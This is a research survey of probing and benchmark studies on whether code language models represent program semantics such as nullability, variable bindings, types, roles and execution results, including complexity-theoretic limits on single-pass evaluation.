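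Nullability depends on all possible runs of a program, whereas the truth of `a > b` depends on a single run. To track nullability, a model has to retain what a condition established and where that stops applying. The dmodel study *how language models understand nullability* used 15 small programs to test whether models of various sizes, at various stages of training, correctly complete code that handles nullable values. The models learned to handle nullability within a local scope before they learned to follow it through the whole program. The study also trained a probe to read, wherever the program uses a variable, whether the model treats it as nullable. It reports that this internal concept develops as models get larger and train for longer.

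dmodel argues that models must understand nullability because they can write code that deals with it. But a model could write many such checks by habit, since programmers often put one after a search. The growth with size and training makes it less likely that the probe does all the work, because the same kind of probe should then succeed on any model. It does not rule out surface cues such as a nearby `None`. A stricter test would compare the same variable just inside and just after an `if x is not None:` branch, where the nearby words are almost the same but the nullability differs.

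Researchers can test what a model knows about consequences during a particular run by asking it directly. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 243 questions about the inner workings of programs. Gao and colleagues call these questions probes, but they involve no classifier and no hidden states. They ran the programs, recorded the value of every variable at every step, and had language models turn the records into questions, which human experts then checked. A typical question is what value a variable has just after a `break` statement runs. The questions cover arithmetic, logic (compound conditions and nested branches), state (the history of variables) and boundaries (such as the last iteration of a loop).

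They also collected 255 solutions to 60 problems, with several differently written solutions to each, and asked eight models to predict the outputs. The first column of figures below gives the percentage of problems for which a model predicted the output of every solution correctly on every test. The other two give its scores on the logic questions, first when answering directly and then when prompted to reason in steps.

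| Model | All outputs right, answering directly | Logic questions, answering directly | Logic questions, reasoning in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 10.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8 | 32.3 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.2 |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in the first two rows "superficial execution". GPT-5 and o3 predict final outputs well but fail most questions about what happens during execution, so they apparently reach the outputs by some shortcut.

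The other rows make this reading doubtful. Claude 3.7 gets two thirds of the logic questions right but rarely gets all the outputs right, which is hard to explain if both tests measure how well a model follows the program. GPT-5 and o3 are also built to reason before they answer, whatever the prompt. If o3 could not follow conditions, asking it to reason in steps would be unlikely to raise its score from 10.5 to 75.0. The low scores may instead come from how the models interpreted the direct prompt or formatted their answers. Six of the seven models in the table score near 70 when they reason in steps, and those scores are probably a better guide to their ability.

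*CoRE* cannot show whether logic is harder than the other areas, because many of its questions involve more than one area. Of the 243 questions, 178 involve logic and 185 involve state, so at least 120 involve both. With step-by-step reasoning, the eight models averaged 66.0 on logic and between 67.4 and 69.3 on the other areas.

### What one pass cannot compute

These experiments measure what particular models do. Complexity theory adds a limit that holds for any weights a model could learn. The limit applies when the model must read a formula and give its truth value in a single pass.

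The limit depends on two classes of problems, both defined by Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network without loops whose gates each compute a simple function such as AND. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is roughly the number of steps the circuit takes when all its gates run in parallel. In both classes, the number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length n.

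- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates of at most two inputs each, and with a depth proportional to log n. Doubling the input adds only a constant number of steps.
- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output "true" if more than half of their inputs are true.

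Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists expect NC1 to be larger, but nobody has proved it.

Buss showed in *The Boolean Formula Value Problem Is in ALOGTIME* (1987) that evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1, meaning that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into a formula to evaluate. If TC0 contained this problem, it would therefore contain all of NC1.

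*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers lie in TC0 if they store numbers with a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. Roughly, each layer gathers information from all tokens by adding and averaging, which threshold circuits can do at a fixed depth, and the number of layers does not grow with the input. Evaluating Boolean formulas is NC1-complete, so unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class, no such transformer can evaluate every Boolean formula in one pass.

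Boolean formulas are hard to evaluate when they nest `and` and `or` inside each other in arbitrary ways, so that the value of one part decides whether another part matters. Length alone does not make them hard. Evaluating a thousand variables joined by `and` only requires checking whether any of them is false. A chain of exclusive ors is true when an odd number of its variables are true, and counting is within TC0.

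The same limit applies to arithmetic. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and any Boolean formula becomes an arithmetic expression:

p and q = p·q

not p = 1 − p

p or q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Each variable appears as often in the arithmetic expression as in the Boolean formula, so the expression is not much longer. A method that evaluates all arithmetic expressions would therefore evaluate all Boolean formulas too. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Guhao Feng, Bohang Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a corresponding limit for transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps the numbers from growing. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows only polynomially with the length of the expression, there is a length at which a transformer cannot directly evaluate every expression.

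They also proved that a transformer of fixed size can solve these expressions if it writes out the intermediate steps. Modulo 11, one such derivation is:

(7 − 3) × (2 + 5)
= 4 × (2 + 5)
= 4 × 7
= 6

The model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use everything written so far. Each pass has to, at most, find the next operation, compute it and copy the rest. Longer expressions get more passes through the same number of layers. Boolean formulas can be reduced in the same way, one operator at a time.

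A transformer that writes out its steps can go beyond evaluating a formula and decide satisfiability, which means determining whether any assignment of truth values makes the formula true. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) constructs a transformer whose written steps follow a standard search procedure, guessing values and backtracking when a guess fails. The construction works only for formulas with a bounded number of variables and clauses. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

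### How far the limit reaches

The theorems are worst-case results. A given transformer will fail on some formulas of each sufficiently large size, but it might still correctly evaluate nearly all the formulas that programmers write. The theorems also assume that formulas can be arbitrarily long. For any maximum length, some transformer is large enough to evaluate every formula up to that length.

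If each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B could resolve only one level of nesting, its 28 layers would be enough for an evenly nested formula with 2²⁸ (about 268 million) operands. The condition in the example, `a > b and b != 0`, has only two parts, so the theory doesn't explain why a model would fail on it. It also doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues' models struggled with nested code, since the nesting in ordinary programs is only a few levels deep.

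Depth can still constrain what a small network learns. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) found that a transformer trained on an artificial reasoning task repeats a similar operation, and that its depth limits the number of steps. The transformer works on several parts of the task in parallel and stores intermediate results at selected token positions. A code model that evaluated conditions this way might store the truth value of `a > b` at one token and that of the whole condition at another, so a probe at a single position could miss one of them.

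The limit also applies to linear probes, because a probe adds only one weighted sum to the model's computation, so the transformer and probe together are still in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no linear probe can read the truth value of every long formula from a single pass, however well the model has learned logic. This limit doesn't explain why a probe would fail on a condition of ordinary length.

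## Variables, data flow and program state

To judge a condition such as `a > b`, a model needs the values that `a` and `b` hold at that moment, and programs keep changing those values. Four assignments are enough to show what this involves:

```
a = 7
b = a
a = 2
c = b
```

**Data flow** concerns which assignment each use of a variable refers to. The `a` in `b = a` refers to the first line, and the `b` in `c = b` refers to the second. **Binding** concerns the value a variable holds, which for `c` is 7. Execution changes the whole program state, line by line:

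| After | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 7` | 7 | – | – |
| `b = a` | 7 | 7 | – |
| `a = 2` | 2 | 7 | – |
| `c = b` | 2 | 7 | 7 |

A model can get one of these right without the others. The data flow stays the same if 7 is changed to 40, so a model could trace it without representing any value. A model that always answers with the first number in the program also gives 7 for `c`, without following any assignments. A model that treats `b = a` as a lasting link between the two variables answers 2 instead.

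### Which assignment a use refers to

*Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) probed CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for three relations between statements in Java and C/C++ programs. A statement is data-dependent on another if it uses a value that the other assigned, and control-dependent on a condition that decides whether it runs. In the program from the earlier sections, `c = a - b` is data-dependent on `a = 7` and control-dependent on the `if`. The third relation, control flow, connects a statement to any statement that can run immediately after it.

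A small nonlinear probe took the hidden states of the tokens in each pair of statements and predicted whether the relation held. It predicted better from the trained models than from copies with random weights, and the advantage mostly grew in deeper layers. GraphCodeBERT's training on data-flow arrows made little difference here. Ma and colleagues report that the two models encode these relations equally well, although in their overall conclusions they rank GraphCodeBERT higher for data dependence and control flow.

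They also tested each model's 144 attention heads to see which ones give more weight to tokens in related statements than to other tokens. These are the numbers of heads that passed a statistical test:

| Relation | CodeBERT, Java | CodeBERT, C/C++ | GraphCodeBERT, Java | GraphCodeBERT, C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dependence | 133 | 115 | 135 | 124 |
| Control flow | 129 | 141 | 136 | 139 |
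| Control dependence | 65 | 93 | 71 | 86 |

The high counts in the first two rows are weak evidence about semantics. With more than 10,000 inputs, the test can detect very small differences in attention. Statements that run one after the other are usually on neighbouring lines, so a head that attends to nearby tokens would pass the test for control flow. Data-dependent statements share a variable name, so a head that matches names would pass the test for data dependence. An `if` and the statements it controls need not share a name or be close together, which may be why fewer heads pass the test for control dependence.

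A stricter test of data flow would use pairs of statements that share a variable name but have no data flow between them. In the four-line program, `a = 2` and `b = a` both contain `a`, but the second doesn't use the value from the first. A probe that rejects this pair and accepts `a = 7` and `b = a` has to rely on more than names.

A later version of the study, *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2024), covers seven code models, including StarCoder and Code Llama. It finds that the models learn syntax well but vary in how well they encode these dependencies, and that the larger models are not generally much better than the small ones.

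### A robot on a grid

Data flow does not specify the values variables hold. Jin and Rinard's probes, trained on the states of robot programs, test for execution more directly.

The robot moves on an 8 by 8 grid in which some squares contain obstacles or markers. It follows five commands from Karel, a teaching language: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. `move` has no effect if an obstacle is directly ahead. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text contains the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. The texts never show a grid partway through a program.

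The researchers tested the model by giving it the starting and final grids for 10,000 new tasks and having it write a program for each. Its success rate stayed around 10% for the first half of training, and at one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` commands regardless of the task. From 50% to 75% of training, its programs became much more varied, but the success rate only reached 25%. In the last quarter, the variety hardly changed, while the success rate climbed to 92.4%.

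Jin and Rinard score the probes by the geometric mean of their accuracies on direction, position and obstacles. At the end of training, this score was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 for one with two.

During the second half of training, these scores rose with the model's success rate. For the linear probe, a straight-line fit between the two explains 90% of the variation. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Jin and Rinard measured both quantities only every 4,000 steps, or about ten times in that half. Any two quantities that rise steadily over ten measurements will be strongly correlated.

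They also considered whether the model might be remembering states from its training data. The training texts show final grids only for programs of six or more commands, so the model never saw the result of a shorter one. Yet the larger probe identified the direction about 87–89% of the time after one to five commands. Its accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one command to 74.9% after five, as one would expect if errors build up from step to step. The 93.3% is easy to overrate, though, because if the five commands are equally common, always answering that the robot has not moved is right at least 80% of the time after one command.

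The model also seems to hold some information about commands it has not generated yet. To measure this, Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the program state one or two commands ahead, and compared them with a baseline that assumes the state will not change. The baseline uses the true current state, which the probes have to infer.

| | One command ahead | Two commands ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 61.1 | 60.1 |
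| Probe with two hidden layers | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Assume no change | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the larger probe beats the guess, and only when predicting two commands ahead. The probes' scores also fall much more slowly than the guess's score, which is better evidence of planning.

### Redefining the commands

The probes might still be computing the robot's position from a record of the starting grids and commands in the hidden states. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. They kept the same model, hidden states and programs, calculated where the robot would go under the new rules, and trained new probes to predict those positions. If the hidden states contain only a record of the grids and commands, probes should learn the new rules about as easily as the old ones.

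They tried two sets of new rules. One swaps left and right. The other, which they call adversarial, changes every command. For a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby, the same three commands have these effects:

| Command | Original rules | Left and right swapped | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turns to face east | turns to face west | moves one square north |
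| `move` | moves one square east | moves one square west | turns to face west |
| `turnLeft` | turns to face north | turns to face north | turns to face north |

The probes did worse under both sets of new rules:

| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

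Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states represent the original meaning of the commands, and that the probes cannot have computed all of that meaning themselves. This control is better suited to programs than random labels are, because it keeps the structure that a probe could use to interpret the commands itself.

The size of the model's contribution is harder to judge, because the adversarial rules are probably harder to learn even from a plain list of commands. Under the original rules, two of the five commands turn the robot, and the two marker commands affect nothing that the probes predict. Under the adversarial rules, four of the five turn the robot, so its direction depends on far more of the program. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison because it leaves the difficulty unchanged, but the gaps are then only 5.9, 2.3 and 1.7 points. These gaps may underestimate the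 model's contribution, since the robot's path under the swapped rules is often a mirror image of its original path, and a probe could read the original position and reflect it.

The task is another complication, because the model has the final grids when it writes a program. It may represent a path to a known final state instead of working out the effect of each command. In a further experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and had the model process the original programs, which is closer to reading code. For the state after the last command the model had received, the linear probe scored 60.5 under the original rules and 59.8 with left and right swapped. The probe with two hidden layers scored 82.5 and 82.4. The adversarial rules still lowered the scores, to 51.5 and 77.7, but most of the linear probe's drop came from direction, the feature that those rules make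 harder. Training included no empty final grids, so the experiment may understate the model's abilities. Even so, the evidence that the model executes programs it reads is much weaker than the evidence that it tracks programs it writes.

The setting also differs greatly from ordinary code, since the programs have no variables, arithmetic, conditions or loops, and the model has nothing else to learn. Jin and Rinard did not edit the hidden states to see whether the model would write different commands, so their experiment does not test whether the model uses the program states that the probes decode. It does show that learning to predict text can be enough for a network to learn something about intermediate program states missing from its training text.

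### How a network could follow assignments

Two studies have looked at how a Transformer might compute such states. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a Transformer on programs that assign each variable either a number or another variable. The model has to give the value of one variable, which can require following a chain of up to four assignments while ignoring other chains.

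The model learned this in three phases. At first it guessed among the numbers, then it used a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally it learned to follow the chains. Interventions on its hidden states indicated that it uses them as an addressable memory, with certain attention heads moving information between token positions. In the four-line program above, a mechanism of this kind could find the value of `c` as follows:

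1. At the `a` in `b = a`, an attention head finds the latest assignment to `a` and copies the 7.
2. In a later layer, a head at the `b` in `c = b` finds the assignment to `b` and copies the 7 now stored there.
3. When the prompt asks for `c`, a head at the last token finds the assignment to `c` and copies the 7 again.

Each link in the chain takes at least one layer, so a probe at `c = b` would find nothing in the first layer even if the model's final answer is correct.

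Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied language models that had learned to work out the order of some objects after a series of swaps. One mechanism they found resembles an associative scan, a procedure that combines neighbouring steps before it knows the state they start from. The same idea works for assignments:

| Round | Lines combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
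| 1 | 1 and 2 | `a` and `b` become 7 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | `a` becomes 2, and `c` takes whatever value `b` has |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | `a` is 2, `b` is 7 and `c` is 7 |

Each round doubles the number of lines covered, so eight lines take three rounds and a thousand take ten. This suits a network with a fixed number of layers. It also means an early layer may hold only a rule for `c` and not yet its value, so a probe for the value would fail there even though the model has already done part of the computation.

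The other mechanism starts with a shortcut, checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Three objects have six possible orders, and an even number of swaps can lead to only three of them, so this check rules out half. The model then uses a scan to choose among the rest. Ordinary assignments don't offer this shortcut, because `a = 2` erases the old value, whereas a second swap can always undo the first. Li, Guo and Andreas found that the two mechanisms differ markedly in robustness.

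Neither study shows that a large code model follows ordinary programs in these ways. Even if a probe can decode a binding, that binding may not affect the model's answer, as the next section discusses.

### Training on code and on execution

If predicting code teaches a model to track variables, the skill might carry over to other kinds of text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this with English descriptions of seven boxes. The prompt lists the contents of each box and describes up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. The model then has to state what each box contains at the end. Kim and colleagues compared general models with versions trained further on code.

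Results are reported separately for boxes that no operation had changed, since a model can get those right by copying the first description. Llama 7B was correct on 97.9% of unchanged boxes but only 4.3% of changed ones.

On the changed boxes, code training clearly helped DeepSeek 7B and Llama 2 13B and 70B, but the gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. With or without code training, Llama 2 7B did no better on these boxes than random guessing among the objects mentioned with each box. The same was true of Gemma 8B after more than two operations.

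The code versions had also received much more training. Code Llama's further training used 500 billion tokens and DeepSeek-Coder's used 2 trillion, so some of the improvement could come from the amount of training rather than from the code. Separating the two effects would require a third version trained on as many tokens of ordinary text. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from further training on mathematics, but those datasets were smaller. They also tested only the models' answers, so their results don't show what changed inside the models.

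Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, compared a code model's hidden states before and after further training. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by standard reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a program it writes passes all its tests. For the other version, they added a task about execution. Whenever the model wrote a program that ran but gave the wrong output, it later received that program with an input and had to predict each variable's final value. The reward was the share of values it got right. For the four-line program, answering a = 2, b = 7 and c = 2 would earn two thirds of the full reward.

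The added task improved execution prediction much more than program writing. On a benchmark for predicting a function's output, the original model scored 60.8%, the version with standard training 66.0% and the version with the added task 85.0%. Their average scores for writing programs were 57.8%, 60.9% and 63.7%, respectively.

For the probing experiment, each model wrote solutions to problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Jiang and colleagues ran the solutions, recorded the final value of every numerical variable, and fed the code back into the model that had written it. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each variable's final value from the hidden state at its last occurrence. In every layer, the error was lower for the version with the added task, especially in the middle layers.

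This is one of the few experiments to look for variables' run-time values inside a full-sized code model, so it is unfortunate that its design leaves so many other explanations open:

- The training and test examples for the probe come from the same problems with different inputs, so the probe can learn what values are typical for each problem.
- Each model's probe was tested on that model's own programs. The version with the added task may write programs whose values are easier to predict.
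- Jiang and colleagues describe feeding the code back into the model but do not mention the input. Without the input, the text of a function usually doesn't determine what its variables will hold.
- A variable's last occurrence may come before its value, as in `c = b`, where the hidden state at `c` cannot depend on the `b` that follows.

They report no control task or shuffled-label test that would help rule these out. The lower error fits the idea that training on execution strengthens the encoding of values, but the much better scores on execution prediction are stronger evidence that the training changed something relevant.

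### Types and roles

Two studies from 2026 probed for properties of variables that are less specific than their values. One such property is a variable's type, the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number or a list of strings. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) looked for types in two code models, SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). The study used matching programs generated in Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with its name partly hidden. At the point where the model fills in the name, the study used linear probes to identify the types of the function's argument and result, each from eight possible types.

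The probes identified argument types very well. When the training and test programs were in the same language, selectivity was 84–87 points out of a maximum of about 87.5. Control accuracy stayed near chance, so selectivity here is accuracy above guessing. The probes also worked across languages, which makes it less likely that they relied on one language's notation. A probe trained on SantaCoder's hidden states for Python without annotations reached 73 points on Java, and one trained on CodeLlama's reached 47.

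The type of the result is a better test of semantics, since the model has to determine which function fits the argument and then what that function returns. But in Java and annotated Python, the answer appears just before the call, as in `int y =`. Only the Python programs without annotations require the inference. On those, selectivity was 44 points for CodeLlama and 40 for SantaCoder, well above chance but far below the scores for argument types.

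Gorgone and Carcassi also gave variables misleading names, such as `var_str` for a whole number. On Python without annotations, selectivity for argument types fell from 84 to 61 points in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. The encoding therefore depends partly on names, but much of it remains when the names are wrong. Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use these types when writing code.

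A variable's role describes how its value changes as a program runs. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, used eleven roles from research on how people understand programs. A "gatherer", for example, adds up values, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, like `best` in this code:

```
if x < best:
    best = x
```

Without the condition, `best` only keeps the latest value, which is a different role. A variable's role thus depends on its behaviour over many steps, though a reader can usually recognise it without running the program.

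Vasson and colleagues automatically labelled the roles of variables in 126,926 real source files, then probed five general-purpose models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They matched each variable that has a role with a similar one that does not. The probes' average precision was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing. But a simple classifier that used only short strings of characters from the code sometimes did nearly as well. For the role of most-wanted holder, it reached 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes.

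They then edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81–88% of pairs, and the text classifier did so in 75%. In yes-or-no classification, however, the probes still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. The probes respond to the behaviour that defines a role, but much of their score seems to come from the surrounding code. Giving the variable a neutral name made little difference.

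The probes' accuracy depended heavily on the position of the hidden state. In one of the tested layers, probes at the variable itself ranked 50–59% of the edited pairs correctly, while probes at the end of the statement ranked 79–92% correctly. This is probably because the expression that determines a variable's new value often comes after its name.

Interventions gave little evidence that models use these roles to write code. When Vasson and colleagues removed role-related directions from Gemma 2 2B, the role disappeared in 41 of 91 cases, but the program passed its tests in only 2 of those. Across the models they tested, changing role-related directions was no more reliable than changing random ones at producing working programs with a different role. The interventions may mostly have damaged the models' ability to write code.

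### Programs that an agent is editing

The variables in these experiments come from short programs or single files. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* applies linear probes to models working as agents on real software projects, where they read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. The models were Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, and the data came from 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks.

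The probes predict four properties of the whole program after its latest edit: whether it can be parsed, whether it passes all the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether a test that used to pass now fails. The best probe for passing all the tests reached an AUROC of 0.83, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.50. Middle layers gave the best results. It was hard to predict whether a program could be parsed on one of the two benchmarks, where more than 92% of programs parsed, but AUROC reached 0.78 on the other.

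Whether a program passes a test suite depends on what the program does, so these labels are semantic in the strict sense. But a hidden state can help predict them without representing the program's behaviour. It may instead encode how hard the task is, or the results of tests the agent has just run, and comparison with shuffled labels does not rule out either.

The paper also reports that probes can predict the properties of later versions of the program up to about 25 steps ahead, and concludes that the agents anticipate their own edits. But the median attempt has 52 steps and only two edits, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later, though the longer attempts used for this analysis may contain more edits. A useful comparison would be the baseline Jin and Rinard used for their robot, which assumes that nothing will change. Evidence of anticipation would be clearest where that assumption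 is wrong, such as when a program fails its tests now but will pass them after the next edit.

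## Answers present inside the model but missing from its output

A probe can recover the right answer from a model's hidden state even when the model gives a wrong one. Yuchi and colleagues showed this with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" In seven general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, linear probes identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. The same models answered correctly 50–70% of the time when asked in words, compared with 50% for guessing.

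### Comparing numbers in two notations

The researchers generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with 2 to 9 digits and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. They trained the probes on 8,000 pairs and tested them on 1,600 others, using the hidden state at the last token of the question. When they asked for an answer in words, they put one solved example before the question. They then fine-tuned each model on the training pairs, both with and without an extra term for the probe. The figures are percentages of correct comparisons, and all columns except the probe column refer to answers in words.

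| Model | Original model | Probe on original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
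| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Some of the wrong answers depend on the position of the numbers more than their values. Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the solved example, and it switched positions when the researchers swapped the two numbers in that example. All the models improved with up to five examples, but they still did about as well as guessing when the two numbers were within roughly 7% of each other.

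The first two columns also compare a probe that learned from 8,000 labelled pairs with a model that received one example. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs closes 34 of the 39 points between the averages. Fine-tuning may build an ability that the model lacked, so this does not prove that the comparison was already present in the model. But it suggests that much of the gap exists because the model had not learned the task's format.

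The probe, rather than the model, could also be comparing the numbers, by subtracting one magnitude from the other. Yuchi and colleagues checked this by predicting the two magnitudes with separate probes and comparing the predictions. These comparisons were no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other, but the direct probe remained much more accurate in four of the seven models. They infer that those models probably do the comparison, although the direct probe might be using more precise copies of the digits.

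In the last column, the training objective is

total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

so training also rewards hidden states from which a probe can read the comparison. The average gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 3.2 points, but it ranges from 11.1 points for one DeepSeek model to a loss of 0.6 for Llama 3.1. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal representations lead to better answers. The extra term also gives the model a second training signal from the same labels, which might help by itself. They acknowledge that they did not change hidden states while a model was answering, so the experiment does not show how the model uses them.

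### Detecting wrong sums

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probed a general model, Gemma 2 2B, on additions such as `327+471`. The probes used the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer, and predicted only the first digit because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. The researchers selected 800 sums so that the model answered half of them correctly.

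*Do code language models capture program semantics? Probing for numbers and logic* trained some probes to predict the digit the model would write and others to predict the correct digit. In the last layers, both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. A probe that detected only the model's own answer would have found the correct digit in about half the cases, so the hidden state must also hold information about the correct digit that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

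To test whether the probes were doing the addition, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5. Small nonlinear probes recovered each digit of the two operands there with 88–100% accuracy, but probes for the sum worked only in much later layers. This is reasonable evidence that the model contributes to the sum, though 560 training examples are few for teaching a probe to add. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

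They also trained probes to predict whether the model's first digit would be right, again with more than 90% accuracy. Without further training, these probes were about 85% accurate on additions that Gemma wrote while solving word problems. The best probe flagged 200 of 685 such steps, and 178 of the flagged steps were wrong. When the researchers asked Gemma to redo the flagged steps, it corrected 21 of the 178 at best.

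### Availability and Readiness

Chen and colleagues ask when an answer that a probe can read becomes readable by the model itself. They generated 24,300 short Python programs in six families and ran each one to get its single-digit answer. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 13 of them from the Qwen families, and used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for most of the detailed experiments. Each prompt contains a program and ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, so the next token should be the answer.

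**Availability** and **Readiness** are two measured properties of the hidden state at the last token. The answer has reached Availability when a linear probe identifies it from that state. The probe chooses among the ten digits and "none of these", an option it learns from additional programs with longer answers. The answer has reached Readiness when the model's remaining layers can also produce it from that hidden state without access to the program.

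**Context-Stripped Decoding** (CSD) tests the second property:

1. Run the model on the program and the question, and save the last token's hidden state after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the question alone, and replace the last token's hidden state after the same layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and subtract the scores that the question alone produces.

The subtraction is there because the question alone strongly favours the answer 1. Readiness begins at the first layer where the probe and CSD are both right. Chen and colleagues call the interval between the two properties Brewing.

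A loop program based on one of theirs shows what this means:

```
def step(n, x, y):
    for _ in range(n):
        x, y = y, x + 1
    return x

result = step(4, 3, 4)
```

The pair (x, y) goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the answer is 5. The readings below are invented, but their timing follows the average for loop programs across the 16 models, scaled to the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

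| After layer | Probe's answer | CSD's answer | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none of these | 1 | not yet available |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | available |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | available but not ready |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | ready |
| 27 (the last) | 5 | 5 | the model answers 5 |

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap between Availability and Readiness averaged 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across all 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. The gap can't be negative, because Readiness requires the probe to be right as well. When the researchers timed the probe and CSD separately, the probe was right at least as early as CSD in 74.2% of programs.

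The start of the gap is uncertain because a single lucky prediction counts as Availability. In the first 15% of layers, the probes' average accuracy ranged from 20% to 72%, depending on the model and the program family. Some answers are more common than others, and some appear as digits in the program, so part of this early accuracy may be unrelated to execution. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis requiring two or three correct layers in a row, and the average gap stayed around 10 layers. This requirement removes isolated lucky guesses but not a bias that neighbouring probes share. Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the model would help measure such a bias.

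The name Brewing suggests that the model gradually converts the available answer into a usable form. However, later layers can still attend to the program in a normal run, so the measurements are also consistent with those layers working out the answer from the code, without using the early version that the probe detected.

### Four outcomes

Chen and colleagues sort the programs by what happens after the answer becomes available:

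- **Resolved**: the answer becomes ready, and the model's output is right.
- **Overprocessed**: the answer becomes ready, but the output is wrong.
- **Misresolved**: the answer never becomes ready, and CSD settles on a wrong digit in the last quarter of the layers.
- **Unresolved**: the answer never becomes ready, and CSD does not settle on any digit.

These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They leave out the programs whose answer never became available, which were at most 5.9% of a family.

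| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking (passing a value along unchanged) | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Computing (several arithmetic steps) | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Conditional (choosing a branch) | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function call (computing through nested functions) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
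| Unrolled loop | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| Unweighted average | 41.2 | 26.5 | 8.5 | 23.8 |

The model was still right on 17.7% of the programs in the last two categories, where the answer never became ready and in some cases never became available. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers depend on the program's text, which CSD removes.

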